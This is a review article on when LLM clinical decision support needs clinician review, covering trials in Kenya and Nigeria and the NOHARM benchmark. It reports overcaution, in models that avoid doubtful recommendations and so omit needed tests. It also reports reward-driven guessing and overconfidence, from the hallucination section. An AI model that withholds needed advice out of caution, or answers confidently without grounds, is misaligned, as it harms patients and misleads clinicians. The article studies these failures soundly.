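# When AI-supported clinical decisions need a clinician's review, and when the evidence supports acting without one

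## What human review means and what would show it is unnecessary

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots. They are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft text. In medicine, they draft discharge summaries, suggest diagnoses, search patient records and, in some products, talk to patients directly. Most of these uses are clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice but leaves the decision to the clinician. The open question is when an LLM's output can take effect on a patient before a clinician has approved it, or without a clinician ever seeing it.

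Clinicians make mistakes, so it is unreasonable to require a model to make none. But doctors' agreement with a model, or a pilot in which nothing went wrong, is weaker evidence for dropping review than it sounds.

### How a model arrives at a recommendation

The model receives text that includes a patient's history, a question and perhaps some guideline passages that the surrounding software has looked up. It builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* explains that, because of this draw, the same input can give different outputs even with the same model and settings. Usually only the wording changes, but sometimes the advice changes too. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models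 into toxicological risk assessment* describes how a single token can shift the meaning of a sentence and change everything generated after it. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random the draw is, though this isn't guaranteed to eliminate it. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, call a low temperature usually necessary for healthcare.

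The remaining variation depends heavily on the model and the task. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* gave models the same vignette (a written patient case) five times in a row, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. The four decisions tested were deliberately ambiguous, so this figure is closer to a worst case than an average. The review *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* cites a breast cancer study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses stayed fully consistent across repeated queries. It also cites a head and neck cancer study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses were always consistent. Both models are now old. Runs with similar average scores can also differ on individual cases. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication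 preparation*, three runs scored about the same overall, but any two agreed on only 95.1 to 96.6% of the 408 individual classifications.

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested GPT-5.2 on telephone triage, where a nurse decides from a short intake note whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or rest at home. Asked directly, the model chose the correct disposition in 47% of 566 synthetic cases. Repeated runs showed that its errors were systematic, so taking a vote across five runs would not have helped much. Accuracy rose to 95% with the company's system, in which the model answers a published guideline's yes/no questions one by one and a fixed rule turns the first "yes" into the disposition. The test somewhat favors this design because the guideline's own publisher wrote each case to probe one guideline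 question. The system also treats anything missing from the note, such as an unrecorded symptom, as a "no".

Fluent prose doesn't show whether a model has good grounds for its answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces "hallucinations", plausible statements that are false, to training and grading that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero. A model tuned to such tests learns to answer with the same fluency whether or not it has good grounds. McKinney and colleagues note that readability scores measure form, and that a readable passage can still be wrong.

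Irrelevant features of the input can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patient messages in a more emotional or colloquial tone and compared the models' triage advice with physicians' judgments of the original messages. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five (now dated) models on the originals, lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy. Some rewrites may have changed the clinical picture, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after the rewrite. In those cases, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across changes of tone and gender, while the physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point.

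### Levels of human involvement

At the most cautious level, the clinician decides with advice. The model suggests a diagnosis or a drug, and nothing happens unless the clinician acts. Under **review before action**, the model prepares the decision, such as a prescription renewal, and a clinician must approve it before it affects the patient. Both require a clinician's agreement, but a clinician who takes advice has often already examined the patient and formed a view, whereas a reviewer may start from the model's finished answer.

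In **retrospective review**, a clinician checks every decision after it has taken effect. In **sampling review**, clinicians check only a share of decisions afterwards. If they check 5%, a given error has a one-in-twenty chance of being checked, so sampling helps estimate the error rate but does very little for the patient affected by the error. At the last level, **escalation only**, a clinician sees a case only when the AI hands it over instead of deciding it. Products can combine levels, for instance by sampling the decisions that the AI did not escalate.

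*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical LLMs on a scale from L0, general information without personal advice, to L3, agents that plan actions and queue them for sign-off. This scale differs from published risk tiers, which sort uses by the harm an error could do. Even at L3, a clinician approves each action. Retrospective review, sampling and escalation all give the system more autonomy than that, so a benchmark result that supports an L3 system is little evidence for using them.

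*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common terms for three levels of human review. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors decisions and intervenes in exceptions, and a human over the loop reviews aggregate performance. In-the-loop control is the strongest and the slowest, and at high volume reviewers start approving decisions without properly checking them. On-the-loop monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades over time. Over-the-loop review scales well but detects harm to individual patients late.

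Escalation depends on the AI flagging the right cases, which two standard measures describe. **Sensitivity** is the share of patients needing a clinician whom the system escalates. **Specificity** is the share of patients not needing one whom it doesn't escalate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients need a clinician and the system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It escalates 18 of the 20, misses 2, and also escalates 98 patients who did not need it. A developer can raise sensitivity by escalating more patients, but if clinicians end up seeing everybody, the automation achieves nothing. Missed cases are the harder problem. McKinney and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs are overconfident, which is a serious flaw when safety depends on the system identifying its own doubtful cases.

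### Three questions that get confused

Deciding whether to drop clinician review raises three questions: whether the model alone is as safe as usual care, whether a reviewer improves on the model, and whether someone can still catch or reverse an error after the action. People who argue for dropping review often answer one of these questions and draw a conclusion about another.

McKinney and colleagues list the common trial comparisons: physicians against LLMs, physicians with an LLM against physicians without one, and LLMs alone against LLMs with physicians. A trial of physicians with and without an LLM tests whether the advice helps. Even if it does, the trial can't show what would have happened if the advice had gone straight to patients, because the physicians were free to ignore bad suggestions. To learn whether the model alone is safe enough, researchers must compare it with the care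 patients would otherwise get, which in some places means a long wait or no care. Measuring what the reviewer contributes requires comparing the model alone with the model plus reviewer.

It is tempting to assume that a second pair of eyes can only help. A little arithmetic shows why it might not. Let *e* be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils by overruling them. The error rate after review is

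*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Take a model that errs in 2% of cases and a reviewer who corrects half the errors but wrongly overrules 1% of the good decisions. The result is 1% + 0.98%, or 1.98%: a great deal of physician time for no visible gain. If the reviewer wrongly overrules only 0.1%, the rate falls to about 1.1%. So the better the model gets, the more careful a reviewer has to be to add anything. (The formula counts all errors as equal, and a reviewer who catches the lethal ones while fussing over trivial ones is still worth having.)

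**Automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is reason not to, lowers *c*. The pressure to automate is greatest where the model is usually right, and automation bias probably does the most damage there too, because a reviewer who has approved 200 good renewals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

A model might match usual care even though a reviewer would still halve its remaining errors. Removing review would then leave some patients worse off, and the case for doing so depends on what else the reviewer could do with the time. Review might also add nothing because the reviewer catches none of the model's errors. Removing it would then do no harm, but the model may still be too dangerous to use.

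Retrospective review protects a patient only if the clinician can reverse the error before it causes harm. A physician who finds the next morning that an AI wrongly renewed a blood pressure tablet can usually phone the pharmacy or the patient in time, but can do little if the AI told a caller with a heart attack to rest at home. An **omission error**, a harmful failure to recommend something needed such as a test or referral, is especially hard to catch and reverse because it leaves no order to cancel and no odd prescription for a pharmacist to query. The reviewer has to work out from the patient's details what should have been recommended, and can't do so if those details were never recorded.

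### Agreement with a clinician

Pilot studies tend to report an **agreement rate**, the share of AI decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made. This rate is easy to collect, but it does not measure harm.

Agreement with a reference answer counts every error equally. In the triage study by Janiszewski and colleagues, the directly prompted model was wrong in 53% of cases. In 44% of cases, it sent people to more urgent care than they needed, which crowds emergency departments. In the remaining 9% or so, it chose less urgent care than the reference or made no choice at all, and these errors are the ones likely to injure someone. The guideline-based system reduced total errors to 5% of cases, but roughly 3 percentage points were still of this dangerous kind. Total errors therefore fell more than tenfold, while the dangerous ones fell about threefold.

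Agreement also tends to be high, even for a poor model, when one answer is much more common than the other. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition documented in 5% of notes. A model that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate and misses every case. Prescription renewals could easily have the same problem. Suppose a physician would approve 95 of 100 requests and refuse 5. The AI also approves 95, and the two agree on 94 of the 100 (92 approvals and 2 refusals), but the AI has approved three of the five requests that the physician would have refused.

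Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest possible improvement on chance. In the renewal example, observed agreement is 94% and chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is (94 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ye and colleagues warn that kappa can look low despite high raw agreement when one category dominates, so it also needs careful interpretation. The simplest remedy is to report the refusals separately.

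**Inter-reviewer agreement** is how often two clinicians reach the same decision when they judge the same case independently. An AI's rate of agreement with clinicians means little without it. If two physicians agree on 80% of cases, an AI that agrees with one of them on 80% does so as often as another physician would. But if the physicians agree on 99%, the same AI disagrees 20 times as often as another physician would.

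The available figures suggest that agreement among clinicians is often modest. Gourabathina and colleagues collected three independent physician readings per case and took the majority as correct. Individual physicians matched the majority 90.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for GPT-4o. If each physician's own vote counted towards that majority, pairs of physicians agreed on average on only about 81% of the yes/no decisions. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' ratings of the same patient varied about twice as much as the models' did, and the gap grew when the scenario allowed only a short visit. In triage with an explicit guideline, the five nurses who checked the cases for Janiszewski and colleagues chose the reference disposition 94.4% of the time.

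When clinicians often disagree with one another, one clinician's judgment is a poor stand-in for the right answer. Some of a model's disagreements with that clinician may therefore not be errors, and its agreement is weaker evidence of safety. A reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer also isn't judging independently, and automation bias then raises the agreement rate when reviewers are scrutinizing the answer least. A fair comparison needs two clinicians to judge the case blind, the AI's decision to be compared with both of theirs, and some follow-up of what happened to the patients.

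### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a pilot avoids all these problems, counts actual serious errors, and finds none. A small true error rate could still produce that result by chance. If the true rate is *p* and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95% upper bound on the error rate. This result is called the **rule of three**. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended using it for series of more than 30 patients, and addressed surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

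A hundred cases with no observed harm are therefore consistent with a true harm rate of up to 3%. With 250 cases the bound is 1.2%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) sets the first two review phases of an AI renewal pilot at 250 patients and then another 1,000. Pilots of this size are unlikely to detect a harm that occurs once in 10,000 decisions.

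| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance that a 1-in-10,000 harm would have shown up at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

A service would need about 30,000 fully checked cases, none with such a harm, to show that the harm occurs no more than once in 10,000 cases. If clinicians check a 5% sample, the service would have to make 600,000 decisions to reach that number. If the harm occurs once among the *n* checked cases, the upper bound on its rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the service would need about 47,000 checked cases. Whether a rate of one in 10,000 matters depends on the harm and the number of decisions. At that rate, a service making a million decisions a year would injure about 100 people annually.

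The rule also assumes that any harm would have been noticed. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. A renewal pilot that relies on complaints will miss the patient whose kidneys slowly fail. The cases must also be independent. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* adjusted its bound because the same children received the varnish repeatedly. At the extreme, 1,000 renewals for 250 patients count as only 250 cases. An LLM's systematic errors raise a similar worry, since 1,000 easy cases provide very little evidence about a type of patient the pilot never included. The rule applies within subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, so if 50 of the 1,000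 patients are over 80, the bound for them is 6%. The count arguably has to restart with each new model version.

Some patients fall ill whoever treats them, so researchers can't expect zero events for many harms. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients, enough to show that the rate of liver events was below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But they expected about 16 such events in that population regardless of the drug, so they added a comparison group.

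A **non-inferiority trial** is the formal version of that comparison. Researchers first set a margin, the largest amount by which the new approach could be worse and still be acceptable. They then assign patients to the AI or to usual care, preferably at random, and conclude non-inferiority only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes anything worse than the margin. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small trial can easily miss one that exists. If 5% of patients under usual care have the outcome and the margin is 2 percentage points, the standard formula gives roughly 1,900 patients per group; with a margin of 1 point, it gives about 7,500. The trial also has to test the proposed arrangement. If clinicians correct the model's mistakes during the trial, a good result supports using the model only with those clinicians in place.

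## Decision support in African primary care: trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Some of the best evidence on LLM advice in ordinary clinical work comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a supervised internship and may diagnose and prescribe without a physician. Officers often have no senior colleague to ask, so for many visits a model is the only available source of a second opinion.

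### What AI Consult does during a visit

Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025. The officer types notes as usual. Whenever she moves on from one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis, medications), the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt summarizes Kenyan guidelines, describes Penda's setting and gives examples of each type of answer. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action within about three seconds.

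Green appears as a check mark and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she still makes the final decision and can leave her plan unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold, until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

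Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward taking it back. Even in the final design, the officer writes something down before the model responds. The model reviews the officer's draft and the officer decides whether to accept the review, which is the reverse of a clinician reviewing the model's decision before anyone acts on it.

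### Better grades, similar outcomes

Penda and OpenAI jointly ran the first large study of this version. OpenAI paid for it, helped with the analysis and selected the physicians who graded the visits. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics could see the tool's alerts. For the others, the tool ran without showing alerts. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

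A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had the tool, used written records to grade a random sample of 5,666 visits. A grade of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error. In the main study period, from March onwards, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18%).

Those are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* cautions that the high baseline and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. When two graders assessed the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was also low (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement between blinded graders tends to shrink a measured difference rather than create one,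 so it doesn't account for the reductions, but it does make the absolute error rates hard to trust.

The tool had much less effect before Penda pushed officers to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and officers who could see red alerts left them unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell from 35–40% of visits to 20%. Such pressure helps when the alerts are right, but it also gives officers a reason to follow wrong ones.

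Patients reported no clear benefit. In a phone call about a week after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the comparison group (p = 0.23), but around 60% of patients never answered. Staff filed 12 patient safety reports. Reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk, but in three it had failed to suggest a safer alternative, including for a drug contraindicated in early pregnancy. An infant with low oxygen died after the tool raised several red alerts, which the officer may never have seen. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the silent version of the tool raised red alerts that nobody could see.

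A more rigorous test began four days after this study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomized trial that randomized clinical officers rather than individual patients, with 52 officers assigned to AI Consult 2.0 and 51 to the same record system without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

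The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and included 9,347 in the main analysis. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Callers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

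Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial found no statistically significant difference.

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the tool than without it, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is the better estimate, but the apparent benefit depends entirely on that adjustment. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that Michigan Public describes is a decrease in the adjusted odds, not in the raw rate.

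The trial's expert panel also graded 2,000 visit records. With the tool, the odds of a better grade were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the completeness of the note and the treatment plan. But the things that the researchers could count hardly changed:

| Measure | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
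| Death or hospitalization | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| Malaria drug given without a positive test | 20% | 24% | 0.76 (0.17–3.43) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in assessed young children | 38% | 36% | 0.91 (0.50–1.64) |

Every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no difference. Some are very wide because only 59 patients received a malaria drug. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. In an analysis the researchers added afterwards, antibiotic spending was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

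Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. By the rule of three, zero attributable events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 1,600, assuming the reviewers could always tell when the tool had contributed. The researchers set no non-inferiority margin for safety and warn against reading their result as proof of equal safety. In their abstract, they nevertheless call LLM assistance "safe". In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says the study shows that AI can be "integrated safely" into clinical work. The data support only the weaker claim that nobody found a serious harm from advice that officers were free to ignore.

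### Why a better plan may not show up within two weeks

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect for an advice tool. If AI Consult cuts treatment errors by 13%, and every treatment failure results from such an error, failures would also fall by 13%, from 2% to about 1.75%. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 140,000 patients, according to the standard formula with the trial's own allowance for clustering. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of about 139,000. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because some patients get worse even after good treatment.

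Most primary care patients recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. If graders find a treatment error in 57% of visits but only 2% of visits end in failure within two weeks, then at most about one error in 28 leads to such a failure. Other harms take longer to appear or fall on other people. Untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke years later, and an unnecessary antibiotic often does the patient no visible harm but contributes to resistance.

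Patients' behavior can be a misleading sign of the quality of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients whose medication a grader considered inappropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those whose medication was considered appropriate. Presumably many of the former had wanted medicine and were content to get it.

Another possible explanation is that the tool improves the notes more than the care. It prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the 2025 study their typical notes were about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A grader who sees only the record may give the same care a higher mark if the officer documented it better.

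### Judging the plan against the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, that could detect this problem. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and revised it after receiving feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later judged both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia, as a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

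The study covered 660 visits. During the opening weeks, a software error always showed physicians the unassisted plan first, so the comparison of their ratings uses only the 491 later visits.

The health workers liked the LLM's advice and used it to change the diagnosis in 41% of the plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. Three academic physicians who compared the written notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own. After the LLM's feedback, health workers requested fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urinary infection and anemia tests that did. They didn't identify significantly more of the patients who had any of these conditions.

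The positive findings in both Penda studies relied on graded notes, as did a positive finding in Nigeria, while results for countable decisions in the Kenyan trial were flat. Better grades are therefore rather weak evidence of better care, though the Kenyan improvement may still be real. The Nigerian health workers were seeing patients beyond their usual scope and said they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Their plans also had no consequences for the patients, which may have made them more willing to try a suggestion. A physician's plan isn't always the right one, and the Nigerian study is a working paper from two clinics that hasn't been peer reviewed.

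### Harmful advice, and whether clinicians filtered it out

AI recommendations can be good on average and still include a small share that are dangerous. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue that LLMs aren't yet safe to triage patients on their own. Part of their case is a Kenyan finding that 7.8% of encounters had actively harmful recommendations, which clinicians adopted fully or partly 59% of the time.

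The original source is *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by some of the people who ran the trial. The study was retrospective, although Sivanathan and colleagues call it prospective. Physicians reviewed the records of 1,469 visits that had taken place between July and September 2024.

The 7.8% comes from an earlier version of the tool, which had the same name and was used in the same clinics. The officer had to press a button and choose one of four prompts, and the reviewed visits all used the one that returned several paragraphs of feedback. This version also used GPT-4o, but it had no colored alerts and its developers hadn't supplied it with Kenyan guidelines. The 7.8% is therefore not an error rate for the version tested in the randomized trial.

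The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 visits and considered 37 of them major concerns. Officers appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42. Together, these 67 cases make up 58% of the 115 (the cited 59% comes from adding two rounded percentages) and 4.6% of all reviewed visits. Penda's quality team checked later patient records and incident reports and confirmed no adverse outcome, but with only 67 patients, the true harm rate could be as high as 4.5% by the rule of three.

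Officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice, a far lower rate than for bad advice, but the two rates may not be comparable. The researchers audited the major concerns and found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan, and officers changed nothing in 62% of visits. Inertia could therefore explain part of the gap. The patient keeps the wrong treatment whether the officer trusted the model or just left the plan alone, but controlled experiments on automation bias are better suited to separating these explanations.

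How much harmful advice a study finds also depends on its reviewers. Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 outputs from this version and found none unsafe among the 99 it could rate. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of that result would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers were probably applying different standards. Finding no unsafe outputs would be much more likely if Penda's team counted only what the later panel called major concerns.

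For the newer version, the closest figure comes from the trial, where the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. At most 82 alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to good advice, and the usual failure was to follow it only partly or not at all.

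Abaluck and colleagues found that health workers in Nigeria were similarly poor at filtering an LLM's recommendations. The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third. On tests and prescriptions, a recommendation was about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that moved their plan closer.

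None of these studies can support removing clinicians from the process, even if clinicians discard good advice and accept bad advice, because all of them tested clinicians with a model and never the model alone. The clinician chose what to ask, examined the patient and wrote the draft that the model commented on. A model that had to collect the history and produce the whole plan might do better or worse than its comments suggest. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its feedback improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

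## Model advice followed without a clinician

In the African studies, a clinician always decided what to do with the model's advice. To estimate what would happen if patients got whatever the model recommended, researchers have to grade the recommendations directly. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, built from 100 real questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists.

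### How NOHARM counts harm

NOHARM stands for Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine. The researchers started with 16,399 electronic consultations, in which a physician describes a patient in writing and a specialist replies after reading the chart. They kept ten cases in each of ten specialties, such as cardiology and dermatology. Specialists had to approve every case, and in 61% of them the researchers adjusted the recommendations or filled in missing details.

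Eight LLMs then proposed good and bad courses of action for each case, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency department. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option on a nine-point scale that combines whether the benefit outweighs the harm with how severe the harm would be. A model makes an error if it recommends a harmful option or leaves out a needed one. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe, so the count of severe errors is conservative in that respect. But the list may lack necessary steps that none of the eight LLMs proposed.

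Wu and colleagues tested 31 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1, along with commercial medical systems that look up reference material before answering. The worst model's advice contained at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, compared with about 8.7% for the best model. These errors are potential harms, since no patient acted on the advice.

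Omissions, such as failing to order a critical test, made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors but only 50.2% of their errors of all severities. The choice of cases explains only part of this imbalance, because omissions also made up 63.9% of severe errors when a program picked options at random.

Making a model more cautious can make it less safe, because models that avoided doubtful recommendations also tended to leave out necessary ones. GPT-5, which was among the models that recommended less, became safer when the researchers prompted it to recommend more, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended freely, became less safe.

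Other benchmarks predict safety only moderately well. NOHARM's Safety score correlated at r = 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and at r = 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Each benchmark therefore accounts for only about 40% of the variation in Safety scores between models. MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, had no significant correlation with Safety. Newer models didn't reliably do better. Gemini 3 Pro, the latest in the test, scored in the middle of the non-OpenAI models. Today's models may well be safer than the ones tested, but a better exam score would be weak evidence of that.

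### Safer than a generalist on average

Ten board-certified internists each answered ten cases from a 30-case subset, using internet search and medical references but no AI. The strongest model scored 9.7 points higher than the internists on Safety (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 12.5), while the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower than the internists. Each case loses 1 point for a mild error, 5 for a moderate one and 25 for a severe one, up to 25 points in total, and the result is converted to a percentage. One severe error therefore reduces a case's score to zero. The 9.7-point difference doesn't mean that 9.7% fewer patients would be harmed.

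A patient who can only choose between the best model and an internist might be better off with the model, at least for questions like those in NOHARM. But the physicians who wrote the questions had already decided they needed a specialist's advice, so usual care was a specialist's answer. NOHARM has no score for specialists because their ratings largely define the right answers. By those ratings, the best model still made a severe error in about one case in eleven or twelve.

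A model can also beat physicians on average and still be wrong about patients whom a physician would have treated correctly. Suppose a model makes a severe error in 9% of cases and a physician in 12%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 1% of cases, and only the model is wrong in about 8%. An ideal reviewer would catch every error in that 8%, cutting severe errors from 9% to about 1%. Real reviewers will catch fewer, but the model's better average doesn't justify letting through the errors they would catch.

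Different models seem to make different errors. Wu and colleagues had a second and a third model revise the first one's advice to make it less harmful. The five best teams of three scored 8.0 points higher on Safety than the five best single models, and mixing models from different companies helped. A second model might therefore do part of a reviewer's job, but so far the evidence comes only from the benchmark.

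Acting on a model's advice is easier to justify when the alternative is no care. A dummy model that only ever recommended reassurance made a severe error in one of every 3.5 cases, a higher rate than any LLM tested. However, the researchers had selected cases for their clinical significance, so doing nothing was bound to score badly.

### When the patient has to ask the question

Physicians wrote NOHARM's questions and knew which details to include. Without a clinician, patients have to work out what to tell the model and what its answer means for them. More than 40 million people a day already turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

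*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of how well model advice works without a clinician, with a preregistered analysis plan. Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five levels of care (from staying at home to calling an ambulance), and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three physicians had all agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

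Participants in three of the groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Correct answers | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
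|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition, model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, mentioned in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition, in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Level of care, model given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Level of care, chosen by the participant | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

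Participants with a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

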